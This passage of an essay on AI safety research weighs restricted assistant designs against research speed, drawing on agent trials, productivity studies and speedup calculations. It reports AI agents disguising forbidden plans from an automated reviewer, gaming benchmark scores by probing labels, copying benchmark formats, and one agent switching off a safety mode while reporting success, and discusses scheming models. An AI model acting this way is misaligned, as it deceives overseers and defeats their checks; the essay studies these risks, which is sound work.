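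Each agent, also based on Claude Opus 4.8, had six days, $3,000 of model use and separate computing credits. The agents did all the engineering without help, and they reviewed the literature, repaired crashed machines and ran hundreds of experiments. The graders still rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

Most of the trouble came from decisions the agents made between experiments. The persona agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other agent considered six approaches and dropped all of them within 14 hours based on small tests, with 110 hours left. It then argued that no such detector could work. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called this a "proof by example" fallacy. Automated reviewers repeatedly judged the agents' drafts inadequate, often for the same reasons the human graders gave later, and the agents responded by adding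 caveats.

Both graders thought the agents' initial hypotheses were reasonable and similar to their own early ideas. So the agents were good at proposing and engineering, but poor at judging when to give up an idea or what would count as enough evidence. A propose-only design leaves those judgements to people, but at its lower grades it also makes people do the engineering, which the agents didn't need help with.

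Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew an AI had written them. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. The team repeated the second project with GPT-5.6 Sol and a different scaffold, and most of the same faults appeared. They couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model because the company had limited the model's AI research abilities. The results are good evidence about mid-2026 agents on this kind of question, but they don't establish how long the weakness will last.

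### What a person in the middle can catch

A propose-only rule, like any text-only rule, keeps the assistant from running commands itself. This protection is most secure at the first two grades. At the third, the researcher runs the assistant's code with her own permissions, so a harmful line she overlooks can do anything her account allows. The code therefore still needs a sandbox, even after she has read it.

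Misleading proposals are harder to deal with. Chen and colleagues scanned every run for cheating and confirmed it in 39 of the 1,601. Most were harmless-looking repeats of the same method in the hope of a luckier score, but in eight the agent tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the automated reviewer. One agent reasoned, "I can defend it as a generic pressure pattern". None of the eight reached the top three on its leaderboard. In a propose-only design, a person would read such a defence, and they might know more than the automated reviewer but would also get tired.

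The problem is worse because it is rare. In ten of the 1,601 cases, the agent built training data that copied a benchmark's format. At that rate, the 163 methods proposed for deception would include about one. A researcher who approved all 163 without reading them would be right about 162 times, so she would have little reason to start reading more carefully. A team could counter this by planting a few bad proposals and counting how many she catches, which would show how far it can rely on her approval.

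Planted proposals wouldn't help against an assistant that wastes the team's time. Ratings of the AI ideas that Si and colleagues tested fell by two points on a ten-point scale after people carried them out, even though nobody was trying to mislead anyone. A model with unwanted goals might produce similar results by steering researchers towards plausible dead ends. Being able to reject proposals also doesn't help a researcher if the assistant leaves out its best hypothesis, because she would see a list of reasonable suggestions and pick one.

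### Guiding agents at the decisions that matter

Instead of approving every run or letting agents work alone, people could steer agents at the important decisions and leave the rest to them. The 2026 research agenda *Human-Guided Agentic Research* proposes studying how to do this. It distinguishes research with a defined destination, such as raising a benchmark score, from research that follows a direction without knowing where it leads. In the second kind, one unnoticed error can invalidate everything that builds on it, and there is no score to reveal the problem. The agenda predicts that safety research will depend more on this second kind than capabilities research does.

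The author's own experience shows how guidance can fail. While studying ways to subvert a safety mode in a coding agent, the author received a report of success and asked the agent to refine the attack. Several exchanges later, the author learned that the agent had simply switched the safety mode off. The explanation was in a long stretch of text that nobody had read closely. The author also admits to habitually accepting one of the next steps the agent offers instead of thinking of another. One suggested fix is to put the box for typing a different idea above the agent's options instead of below them.

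A commenter who does similar research said they had to send agents back to the project's documentation about a quarter of the time. Another compared the human role to that of a journal editor, who can't read every experiment closely and relies on signals about where to look. That commenter also warned against stepping in only when something looks abnormal, because discoveries often begin as anomalies too.

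The agenda is weakest in its reply to the objection that people will slow the work down. It argues that human judgement is worth the delay because small early deviations can grow into large errors, but it offers no measurements. The runs that Kirgis and colleagues describe suggest that the delay could be small if the team chose the right decisions for people to approve. If their second agent had needed a person's consent before abandoning an approach, it would have asked six times in six days, and each time someone could have pointed out that the test was too small. It is less certain that the agent would then have designed a better test, given how it treated the automated reviews.

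## Measured speedups when humans lead the work

A team that keeps people in charge of its experiments can still use AI to work faster. Most measurements of this speedup come from software development, because programmers leave detailed records and their tasks are fairly easy to time. These results are relevant because a project like the deception one involves a lot of programming, although some apply to a restricted assistant much better than others.

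### One scale for the results

Some researchers report a change in time, others a change in output, and others what people believe about their own speed. A speedup factor is the time a task takes without AI divided by the time it takes with AI. If S is the change in time as a fraction, then

speedup factor = 1 / (1 + S).

Tasks that take 19% more time with AI have a speedup factor of 1/1.19 = 0.84, which is a slowdown. Tasks that take 18% less time have a factor of 1/0.82 = 1.22, and tasks that take 4% less have a factor of 1.04.

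Output is harder to convert into a speedup factor. A developer who completes 1.5 times as many pieces of work in the same hours has a speedup of 1.5 only if each piece is as large and as useful as before.

### METR's 2025 trial

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial that METR ran with 16 developers. The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs, in public software projects they had worked on for five years on average. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI, and a simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI on that task. They reported how long they spent on each task, including time spent on any changes after another developer reviewed the work.

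The developers defined each task before the coin toss, so AI couldn't improve the result just by producing longer code or splitting one job into several. Earlier trials had mostly used artificial tasks. In one that Becker and colleagues cite, developers took 56% less time with AI, a 2.27-fold speedup, but they were writing a very basic web server, and the AI's training data probably included many similar programs.

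In METR's trial, tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI. The raw average times differed by 34%, but the tasks where AI was allowed happened to be slightly harder, and the researchers used the developers' forecasts to correct for this.

The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, a 1.32x speedup. After the trial, they still believed it had cut their time by 20%, a 1.25x speedup. Experts in economics and machine learning were further off, forecasting cuts of 39% and 38%. The developers predicted reasonably well which tasks would take longest, so their mistake was specifically about how much AI helped.

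Screen recordings show that developers using AI spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, but they also spent time writing prompts, waiting for answers and checking them. Reviewing and cleaning up the AI's work took 9% of their time, and waiting took 4%. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions.

Becker and colleagues think the slowdown was partly due to the developers' familiarity with their projects and the size of those projects, which averaged 1.1 million lines of code. They say their results are compatible with large speedups on small new projects. A program that fine-tunes a model for half an hour is much closer to a small new project, so 0.84 is probably too low for the programming in the deception project, even with the tools of early 2025.

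### The follow-up and its missing tasks

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. By then many developers were using agents such as Claude Code and Codex. METR (2026) published the results in February.

| Trial and group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval | Speedup factor | Interval as a factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
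| Early 2025, all 16 developers | 19% more | 2% more to 39% more | 0.84 | 0.72 to 0.98 |
| Late 2025, returning developers | 18% less | 38% less to 9% more | 1.22 | 0.92 to 1.61 |
| Late 2025, new developers | 4% less | 15% less to 9% more | 1.04 | 0.92 to 1.18 |

Both of the later intervals include 1, so neither result rules out that AI made no difference. METR calls the data an unreliable signal and thinks the estimates are probably too low, mainly because certain developers and tasks were missing from the trial. More developers than before refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had kept some tasks out of the study for the same reason. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made recruitment harder.

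One developer admitted to leaving out tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it. A simple example shows how much this could matter. Suppose a developer has 100 hours of work, as measured without AI. One task accounts for 20 of those hours and would take 2 with AI, and AI speeds up the rest by a factor of 1.04. The true factor for all the work is

100 / (80/1.04 + 2) ≈ 1.27.

If the developer keeps the 20-hour task out of the trial, METR measures only 1.04.

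There were other problems. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks on which they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of them. Others worked on something else while an agent was running, so they had trouble saying how much time they had spent on the agent's task.

In an independent reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, TFD (2026) pooled the two groups and found a speedup factor of about 1.06. The factor was 1.14 for tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten by at least an hour, and 1.33 for the developer with the largest estimated gain. TFD then assumed that half the tasks and developers were missing and that the missing ones resembled the high end of the data, which raised the overall factor to 1.25. These assumptions favour a large speedup, and TFD doesn't present 1.25 as a best guess. The overall factor could still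 be higher than 1.25, since the missing tasks could have gained more from AI than any that developers submitted.

METR is considering remedies including shorter trials with better pay, fixed tasks, and assigning each developer to work entirely with or entirely without AI. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) adds automated analysis of coding agents' transcripts.

### What people believe they gain

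METR then surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, including 71 researchers and 129 academics and doctoral students. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. When METR (2026) asked how much more valuable respondents' work had become, the median answers were between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording.

The two questions can have very different answers, because AI changes which tasks people choose to do. Suppose a researcher on the deception project works 160 hours a month. She spends 150 on experiments that AI doesn't speed up and 10 on an interactive display of the results that would have taken 100 hours without AI. By the time these tasks would have taken without AI, her factor is

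(150 + 100) / 160 ≈ 1.56.

But without AI she would not have built the display. If the display is worth only as much to the project as 10 more hours of experiments, AI hasn't changed the value of her month's work.

Even the answers about value may be too high. METR found that its own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, and tentatively attributes this to their knowledge of the first trial. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could examine public work by two of them, and concluded that both had overstated their gains. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, so the sample may be unusual in other ways.

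Looking back a year, the respondents estimated a speedup factor of 1.3 for March 2025. METR's first trial, which was running at that time, measured a factor of 0.84 for a different group of people doing different work.

Laboratories' figures for their own staff are also self-reported. METR notes that Anthropic surveyed fewer than 20 people for each of two Claude models and 130 for a later one, and suspects that respondents counted the full time saved on tasks they would otherwise have skipped. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI programming, describes an internal Anthropic study that reported a large self-assessed gain and a rise in the number of code changes per engineer. The changes were counted rather than self-assessed, but the count does not measure whether they were useful.

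### More code than finished software

Records of what developers produce avoid the problem of faulty impressions. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied 802 developers at a software company that set out in June 2025 to double its output with AI within a year. The company counted pull requests, the sets of code changes developers submit for review. The monthly average per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times the baseline.

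Other things changed at the company during those months, so not all of the increase can be attributed to AI. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after the developer started using AI, and allowed for changes that affected everyone in the same month. This gave their main estimate, 1.46. Two stricter methods gave about 1.14 and 1.18, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. The researchers think these methods underestimate a gain that grows with use.

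The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so the developers didn't reach the target just by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. Output rose by 44% in codebases the company had started since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, where the result could be due to chance. That pattern is consistent with METR's first trial, in which experienced developers worked on large, old projects. The company paid for unlimited use of AI tools, so He and colleagues regard its gains as an upper bound for the industry.

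Part of the price was less careful review. The number of pull requests each reviewer handled doubled, and the share that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Applying those shares to the monthly averages gives

- before: 0.39 × 21.2 ≈ 8.3 commented pull requests per developer;
- after: 0.21 × 44.3 ≈ 9.3.

The company therefore doubled its output while the amount of work that received a written human comment rose by only about 12%. Developers didn't reverse a larger share of changes afterwards, which is somewhat reassuring, but this crude test would miss many faults.

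Reviewers elsewhere have also become less thorough. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers between 54,000 and 162,000 pull requests per quarter. People typically reviewed a smaller share of pull requests with traceable AI use than of those without it. The median gap was 8.1 percentage points, but it disappears after weighting by contributor. Comments per thousand lines of code fell for every kind of pull request, including those with no trace of AI.

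*Vibe Coding* cites more worrying data from 22,000 developers, whose review times, bugs and incidents all grew several times faster than their individual gains. The review is not fully reliable, though. METR's follow-up moved the estimate for the original developers from a slowdown to a speedup, but the review describes it as essentially unchanged.

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), the largest study, used records of more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub. It matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active a year earlier. Three generations of tools together raised coding activity by 180%, the number of projects by 50%, and the number of releases, which are versions ready for people to use, by only 30%. More new apps appeared in the main app stores, but Demirer and colleagues found no increase in total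 use.

Developers chose when to adopt these AI tools, and may have done so just as they were starting a busy period. To check for this bias, Demirer and colleagues applied the same method to Docker, a popular programming tool that doesn't use AI. Coding activity settled about 23% higher after developers adopted Docker. Some of that increase could be a real benefit of Docker, so the researchers treat it as an upper limit on the bias. A bias of that size is far too small to explain the rise in coding activity after developers adopted the AI tools, but even a modest bias would matter more for the smaller gains in releases.

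### Chat, code completion and agents

An assistant that only answers questions is more like a chat window or a code-completion tool than an agent. Demirer and colleagues measured activity in commits, which are changes a developer saves to a project's history, and separated the results by tool.

| Kind of tool | Increase in commits | Increase in releases |
|---|---|---|
| Code completion, which suggests text as a developer types | 36% | 10% |
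| Agents that a developer supervises as they work | 109% | 20% |
| Agents that work alone on an assigned task | 34%, counting only the agents' own commits | Not measured |

Randomised field experiments by other researchers found a gain of about 26% from code completion, which is some support for the 36%. The release figure for supervised agents varies much more by product. It was 29% for Claude Code and close to zero for GitHub's own agent and OpenAI's Codex, though different kinds of developers may have chosen each product.

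Moving from code completion to supervised agents roughly tripled the gain in commits but only doubled the gain in releases. If releases are the better measure of useful work, giving up agents would reduce useful work by less than it would reduce commits.

Chat is the tool most like an oracle, but it has the least evidence because none of these studies measured it alone. Demirer and colleagues left chatbots out because developers use them on many platforms and for many purposes. In METR's first trial, developers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with both a chat window and an agent, and the overall result doesn't separate the two.

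The studies also differ on why gains grow over time. Demirer and colleagues followed people who adopted Claude Code soon after its release and found that their output rose sharply once a better model became available. The gain from code completion stayed flat in 2022, when the underlying model didn't change. They conclude that better models explain most of the growth. He and colleagues found that output rose with each developer's accumulated use, but couldn't separate the effect of practice from that of improvements in the models.

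If practice explains the growth, a team that restricts itself to older models can expect its gains to increase as people learn to use the assistant. If better models explain it, the team's gains will stay roughly where they are while other laboratories' gains increase.

### Evidence from alignment researchers

No published trial appears to have timed alignment researchers with and without AI. The 28 safety researchers in Chen and colleagues' study competed against agents, and the study didn't compare researchers who could use an assistant with those who couldn't.

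One safety researcher's account, *I underestimated safety research speedups from safe AI*, explains why the speedup might vary within a single project. At first, the researcher mostly programmed small variations on an algorithm, tested them in under an hour and compared fairly clear scores. After the team moved from toy models to real ones, runs took more than three hours, the measurements were harder to interpret, and more of the work was deciding which variation made sense. The researcher guessed that 6 to 12 months of progress in tools might make this later work 1.5 to 2 times as fast as it had been a year earlier, and thought the earlier kind of work could be sped up much more.

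Longer runs alone would explain part of the difference. Suppose each round of an experiment takes two hours of programming, and an assistant cuts that to one. The factors are

- with a one-hour run: (2 + 1) / (1 + 1) = 1.5;
- with a three-hour run: (2 + 3) / (1 + 3) = 1.25.

Researchers can do other work while a model trains, so those with several projects lose less time. But deciding what to try next, or what a confusing result means, takes their full attention, and nobody has measured how much AI helps with those decisions.

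### What applies to a restricted assistant

METR's finding about mistaken beliefs probably applies to any assistant, because people who use an oracle would also have to imagine how long their work would have taken without it. A laboratory that wants to know whether a restricted assistant is useful should therefore randomly assign tasks to be done with or without it, including tasks that staff would rather not do without AI.

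The results for agents apply best to an assistant that was trained with process supervision but can still edit and run code. Even then, the laboratory would have to show that the assistant is as capable as an ordinary agent. The results don't apply to a text-only assistant, because it can't test a program and correct it before a person sees it.

Code completion is a closer but imperfect comparison for a text-only assistant. The figures come from 2022, and current models can also explain errors and criticise experimental designs. But code completions appear as the developer types, whereas someone using a chat window has to describe the problem and copy the answer back. A text-only assistant could therefore produce a larger or smaller gain than the 10% increase in releases. Scientist AI is even less like the tools in these studies, because it would mainly help people choose experiments.

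He and colleagues report a factor of 1.46, but the company achieved it while people read less of the code. A propose-only team relies on people reading the code for its safety, so a team that kept its standards of review would probably gain less, unless it found more reviewers.

The bottleneck that Demirer and colleagues describe should apply even more strongly, since a propose-only rule deliberately keeps people in the later stages. In their model, each stage combines what arrives from the previous stage with human effort. They estimate that extra material is a poor substitute for that effort, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, where zero would mean that it can't substitute at all. If AI multiplies the material by A and human effort stays the same, the stage's output is multiplied by

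[θ × A⁻³ + (1 − θ)]^(−1/3),

where θ measures how strongly the stage depends on the material it receives.

If the material is proposals for the deception project and θ is 0.5, doubling the number of proposals would raise the number of completed experiments by 21%, and an unlimited supply would raise it by only 26%. The estimate comes from software, and Demirer and colleagues warn that it may not hold in other fields. It also assumes that people don't change how they spend their time. In Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, Demirer recommends moving staff to the later stages, where the work piles up. On the deception project, researchers who no longer had to think of training methods could build and check experiments instead, which would make the gain larger than the formula predicts.

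## How much research speed each restriction gives up

An assistant can make one part of a project much faster without making the whole project much faster. On the deception project, a researcher who gets ideas in minutes still has to build, run and check the experiments. The research speed lost to a restriction therefore depends on which stages it slows and how much of the project's time those stages take.

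Suppose stage i takes a share f_i of the time the project would need without AI, and an assistant makes that stage s_i times as fast. The speedup factor for the whole project is then

1 / (f₁/s₁ + f₂/s₂ + f₃/s₃ + …).

This is a version of Amdahl's law (1967), which describes how much faster a computer program runs on more processors. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies the formula to people working with AI agents, treating the agents as the processors. The parts of a task that need new human thinking limit the speedup, no matter how many agents are added.

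### A worked example with invented figures

Nobody has measured the shares or the speedups for alignment research, so every figure in this example is invented. Suppose that without AI the deception project would spend 20% of its time on ideas, 35% on implementation, 20% on running experiments, and 25% on analysis and checking. An agent makes these stages 5, 10, 5 and 2 times as fast. It can't make a chip train a model any faster, but it can restart a crashed run at three in the morning and keep several going at once. The time that remains, as a fraction of the original, is

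0.20/5 + 0.35/10 + 0.20/5 + 0.25/2 = 0.24,

so the speedup factor is 1/0.24 ≈ 4.2. The same calculation for more restricted assistants gives much lower factors.

| Assistant | Ideas | Implementation | Running | Analysis and checking | Whole project |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full agent | 5 | 10 | 5 | 2 | 4.2 |
| Step-supervised agent, half as fast in the first three stages | 2.5 | 5 | 2.5 | 2 | 2.8 |
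| Assistant that proposes and writes code for people to run | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1.8 |
| Assistant that only proposes | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.2 |
| Full agent whose output doubles the original checking time | 5 | 10 | 5 | 0.5 | 1.6 |

If the assistant can only propose ideas, producing them faster would hardly speed up the research. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), which discusses AI in hardware design, gives a similar example. If one stage takes 20% of the total time, making it 20 times as fast speeds up the whole process by a factor of 1.235, and even making it instant would give only 1.25.

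In this example, letting the assistant write code raises the speedup factor from 1.2 to 1.8, because implementation is the longest stage. Letting it also run the experiments, at 5 times the original speed, would raise the factor to 2.5, so requiring people to run every experiment keeps it at 1.8.

Checking takes up just over half of the time that research still requires with the full agent, so the agent's advantage depends heavily on how easy its work is to check. If its work takes twice as long to check as the team's own work did before AI, the speedup factor falls to 1.6, which is lower than for a team that runs the assistant's code itself. The agent would lose its lead over the step-supervised agent once its work took about as long to check as the team's own work did. A laboratory could avoid this slowdown by checking less, as the software company in the productivity studies did, but its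 results would be less reliable.

A model without outcome-trained reasoning could fall almost anywhere in the lower half of the table. If it made idea generation 4 times as fast and implementation 3 times as fast, and people did the rest, research overall would be 1.6 times as fast. The speedup would be larger if the team could trust the model to run experiments unattended, but that is probably the kind of work it would do worst.

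Real projects divide their time differently. *Barbarians at the Gate*, a 2025 paper on using AI to improve the performance of computer systems, reports a survey of 31 doctoral students in that field and puts algorithm design at 21.5% of their time and evaluation at 20.1%. If AI did both instantly, their research would go only 1.7 times as fast. Speedups for single stages are also hard to estimate from benchmarks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the evidence on automating AI research as mixed, and notes that benchmark results leave out ambiguous goals and the long wait to learn whether an improvement worked.

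The formula also assumes that each stage starts when the previous one ends. If the team that runs the assistant's code did two-fifths of its checking while experiments were running, its factor would rise from 1.8 to 2.2. Carlsmith suggests a looser arrangement, in which automated research continues while people evaluate it and step in only when they find a problem. People are then no longer a bottleneck, but the agents may build on a mistake for some time before anyone notices.

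### Experiments on what restrictions cost

The closest thing to a measurement comes from *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, an Anthropic project by Wen, Qiu and colleagues. They gave nine agents the problem of training a strong model with only a weaker model's labels. They scored each method by the share of the gap it closed between the weak model and a strong model trained on correct labels. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and closed 23% of the gap. The agents closed 97% within five days, using 800 hours of combined agent time and about $18,000. The two groups reached different results, so the comparison doesn't give a speedup factor, but the agents' advantage was clearly large.

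While developing the system, Wen and colleagues also tried restricting the agents. A fixed workflow of proposing, planning, coding, testing and training did worse than no workflow, because the agents had to complete every step even when a quick experiment could have shown the idea was wrong. Having Claude write a large pool of specific ideas in advance did much worse. The ideas clustered around a few approaches, and many that sounded well founded didn't work.

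These preliminary findings come from development runs, which the researchers didn't repeat at full scale. They still suggest that a propose-only team could lose research speed by asking for a list of ideas and working through it. A team that reports each result to the assistant before asking for the next proposal should lose less.

The nine agents improved faster and finished with a higher score when the researchers gave each one a different, loosely worded direction. Without directions, they soon converged on the same few approaches. A person can write nine short prompts in very little time.

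More detailed direction helped in a study at Meta. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) had an agent create benchmarks for other research agents. A lower score means a harder and therefore more useful benchmark. Claude Opus 5 scored 98.0 out of 100 on the benchmark the agent designed alone. On a benchmark about replies to peer reviewers, Opus 5 scored 83.1 when a person had given the agent a one-sentence brief, and 65.9 when a person had written a detailed specification and chosen the sources. On a second benchmark, the extra detail lowered the score less, from 90.7 to 84.4. The unaided result comes from a single run in which the agent also chose the subject, so the comparisons between brief and detailed direction are more reliable.

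Chen and colleagues, by contrast, found that starting from researchers' ideas didn't help their agents. This is probably because their agents already had benchmarks to improve on, while Meta's agent had to decide what was worth measuring. If so, a laboratory can let people choose what to measure without losing much speed, and its research may improve. Having people approve every attempt to raise a score would slow research much more.

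### Why Scientist AI has no figure

The table of speedups omits Scientist AI because there is no basis for any of its entries. LawZero hasn't released a Predictor that a research team could try. The theoretical accuracy results don't provide the figures either, because they describe what happens as data and computing power increase without limit. Bengio and colleagues leave corrections for finite data and computing power outside the scope of their paper, so the results don't show how accurate the Predictor would be at a price a laboratory could afford, or how long it would take to answer.

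It is also unclear which stages the Predictor would speed up. With the invented shares, a Predictor that only made ideas five times as fast would give a factor of 1.2, like any other propose-only assistant. If its estimates were also good enough for the team to skip half of its experiments, the other three stages would take half as long and the factor would be 2.3. Poor estimates could lower the factor below 1 by leading the team to skip experiments that would have worked. A guardrail that often withheld answers would also slow the team down.

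LawZero could narrow this range without new experiments by asking a prototype to rank the 163 methods that Chen and colleagues' agents proposed for deception. It would give the prototype descriptions of the methods and keep the results out of its data. If the best method ranked near the top, Chen and colleagues could have skipped most of their runs.

### Errors that reviewers don't catch

A speedup factor counts finished work, whether or not its conclusions are right. Bowkis and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute argue that automated alignment research could produce a convincing but badly mistaken case that a new AI system is safe, even if the AI agents doing the research never tried to deceive anyone.

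In one proposed programme, each generation of agents helps people estimate the probability that the next generation is scheming, or secretly pursuing a goal of its own. If the risk looks low, the laboratory deploys the new agents, which then help assess their successors.

Part of this work is "crisp", meaning experts can agree on whether it succeeded, as with a proof or a working program. The rest is "fuzzy". People judge some fuzzy questions well, such as whether a photograph contains a bus, but systematically misjudge others. Adding reviewers doesn't help if they all tend to make the same mistake.

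Measuring alignment is a fuzzy task of this kind. A laboratory can't safely give an advanced system the chance to cause a catastrophe and see what it does, so researchers rely on substitutes such as honesty tests and have to judge how much they can learn from them. In the deception project, they have to judge how far a good MASK score supports a claim about a much more capable model.

A team can also make mistakes when it combines evidence. Suppose it thinks a model is equally likely to be scheming or not. It then gets ten papers, each with a result that is twice as likely if the model isn't scheming. If the papers are independent, the odds against scheming become 2¹⁰ to 1, and the probability of scheming falls to about 0.1%. If all ten depend on the same doubtful assumption and amount to one piece of evidence, the odds are only 2 to 1 and the probability is 33%. The team could wrongly treat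 the papers as independent even if it found no fault in any single one.

Human researchers make these mistakes too, but Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why errors in AI research may be harder to find:

- **Approval.** Training on human approval leaves mainly the errors that reviewers tend to miss.
- **Unfamiliar mistakes.** An agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal the purpose of a test to the model taking it, which a person would be unlikely to do.
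- **Shared flaws.** Agents with the same weights and training data tend to go wrong in the same way.
- **Volume.** Reviewers have less time for each result and more trouble seeing how the results depend on one another.
- **Arguments people can't follow.** A solution for a very capable system may use concepts that no reviewer understands.

In most sciences, later experiments expose earlier errors. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible medium, the ether, until experiments and a better theory changed their minds. Alignment researchers may not get the chance to correct their mistakes, because a laboratory could deploy a dangerous system based on a wrong assessment.

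Faster work produces more undetected errors even if agents are no more error-prone than people. Suppose a team reaches 10 conclusions a month and one in 20 is wrong without anyone noticing. The team adds a false conclusion about every two months, but at 4.2 times the speed it adds about two a month, and the speedup factor includes them as progress.

### Starting with work that people can check

A year earlier, Carlsmith gave the main reason to think automation can still help. He would first automate the alignment research that people can check by experiment or formal proof, then use the automated researchers to find better ways to check the rest. He considers experimental alignment research about as easy to evaluate as biology or physics. It has an advantage over them because researchers can examine a model's internals and repeat experiments at computer speed.

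*Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) similarly predicts that AI may speed up formal and theoretical fields first, because programs such as Lean, which verifies mathematical proofs, have made results much easier to check. In alignment, AI may therefore speed up mathematical work on training methods sooner than forecasts of how a future model will behave.

Carlsmith suggests several experiments to study the checking process. Researchers could keep recent string theory results out of a model's training data, then see whether physicists from other fields can use the model to reproduce them. They could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and test whether AI help lets readers find the ones they miss on their own. They could also have one AI argue for a true answer and another for a false one, and compare how often different forms of debate lead an uninformed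 judge to the true answer.

The Anthropic project offers some support for his optimism. Wen and colleagues report that they spent far less time understanding and verifying the agents' methods than they would have spent inventing them. If that held for alignment research generally, checking agents' work would be unlikely to use up all the time they save.

But the same project also shows that a numerical score can be misleading. The researchers hadn't predicted any of the ways their agents cheated. Some agents worked out the correct labels for the examples they were least sure of by changing one answer at a time and checking whether the score rose. In mathematics and coding, methods that exploited quirks of the data even passed tests on unfamiliar data. When the researchers tried one of the best methods with Claude Sonnet 4 on Anthropic's production systems, it gained half a point, which was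 within the noise. They suspect they applied the method poorly, but a team that counted only the benchmark result would have overestimated its progress.

Bowkis and colleagues doubt that checkable work is so easy to separate from the rest. An agent that tests a model for bad behaviour has to decide which behaviours to look for and how to read an ambiguous transcript. Training agents on tasks with known answers helps only if the skill carries over to tasks without known answers, and nobody can measure that directly. Dividing a hard question into easier ones may still leave some that experts disagree about, and current methods don't cover how to recombine answers that share a source of error.

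The two sides disagree mainly about whether better checking of questions with known answers will lead to better checking of questions without them. No experiment has settled this, though both sides propose testing it on finished research that the AI hasn't seen. Carlsmith's order of work makes sense in either case because it uses fast agents where people are most likely to notice mistakes. It gives less reason to trust a fast safety assessment, which he agrees is partly conceptual and therefore among the hardest work to check.

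### Which restrictions make checking easier

Interface restrictions do almost nothing about undetected errors, because a text-only answer can still be convincing and wrong.

Under a propose-only rule, the assistant supplies hypotheses and people run the experiments. This reduces the volume of results, because people can run only so many experiments. Any implementation mistakes are then made by people, and their colleagues are more likely to know where to look for them. The assistant's proposals may still contain the kinds of error that reviewers miss.

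Process supervision favours work that an overseer can follow, so it gives up some good strategies she wouldn't recognise. It also rewards work that merely looks right to her. If she approves steps one at a time, she may also miss that ten steps, each of which looks sound, depend on the same bad assumption.

Avoiding outcome-trained reasoning removes one incentive for a model to exploit a test, but if the developer trained the model on human ratings, it still has an incentive to seek approval. An older model might make mistakes that researchers are more familiar with, but if a team used it for everything, the same flaws could still affect all of the team's work.

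Scientist AI addresses more of the checking problem than the other designs, at least in theory. Its training wouldn't reward it for winning approval, and a reviewer could dispute any single statement from the Explainer. A correct Bayesian calculation would also give less weight to ten papers with a shared assumption than to ten independent ones. However, a real Predictor might miss the shared assumption, and a laboratory that used one Predictor for all its research would be exposed to any flaw in it. LawZero says that the proposal's assumptions would benefit from "empirical stress-testing".

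A laboratory could use other AI systems to help with checking, but they aren't yet good enough to replace people. Li and colleagues built a benchmark called HackBench and found that current research agents couldn't locate reward hacks well enough.

It is also unclear how well people would catch flaws in AI outputs. *Preparing for Automated Alignment* proposed testing this by giving safety researchers faulty outputs in a blind test, but the author later decided that the plan mostly didn't work in its current form. According to the author, the closest existing study had several teams examine a model that researchers had tampered with. Without an error rate for reviewers, a laboratory can't tell how much of a measured speedup is real progress.

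### The designs compared

No study has tried these designs on the same project, so the evidence for each comes from a different kind of test.

| Design | Limit | Stages that slow down, compared with a full agent | Evidence so far | Still unmeasured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confined oracle | Text answers only | Implementation and running | Gains from code completion, which is only a loose comparison | Time that a current text-only model saves researchers |
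| Scientist AI | No training on the effects of its answers; few actions | Probably implementation and running | A mathematical safety argument, but no prototype | Accuracy, cost per answer and effect on research speed |
| Process-supervised assistant | Rewards for approved steps | Possibly ideas, implementation and running | Three artificial tasks from Farquhar and colleagues | Performance on long research projects, and how often overseers approve a hack |
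| Model without outcome-trained reasoning | Choice of model | Implementation and running, especially on long tasks | Large gains from outcome training in mathematics | Research quality and cheating in two models that differ only in this training |
| Narrow assistant | One field of knowledge | Any stage that needs knowledge from outside the field | None for alignment research | Whether it could do useful alignment work at all |
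| Propose-only assistant, hypotheses only | People design and run the experiments | Implementation, running and checking | Si and colleagues' trial of AI ideas; development runs by Wen and colleagues | Progress when people run the experiments and report each result to the assistant |
| Propose-only assistant that also writes code | People run the code | Running and checking, and implementation to a lesser degree | Productivity studies of programmers | How many flaws people miss when they read the code |
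| Automated alignment researcher | Sandbox and automated checks | None by design, though checking may take longer than before AI | Experiments by Chen and colleagues, Kirgis and colleagues, and Wen and colleagues | Time people need to check its work, and how many errors they miss |

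## Can restricted safety research keep pace with automated capabilities research?

A safety team can afford to work slowly if it still finishes before anyone builds the systems it is worried about. How long it has depends on capabilities research, which makes AI systems more able as opposed to safer. The pessimistic argument about restricted assistants has four premises:

1. Restrictions bind safety researchers and nobody else.
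2. Progress in safety depends on labour that agents would speed up.
3. Agents are in fact speeding up capabilities research.
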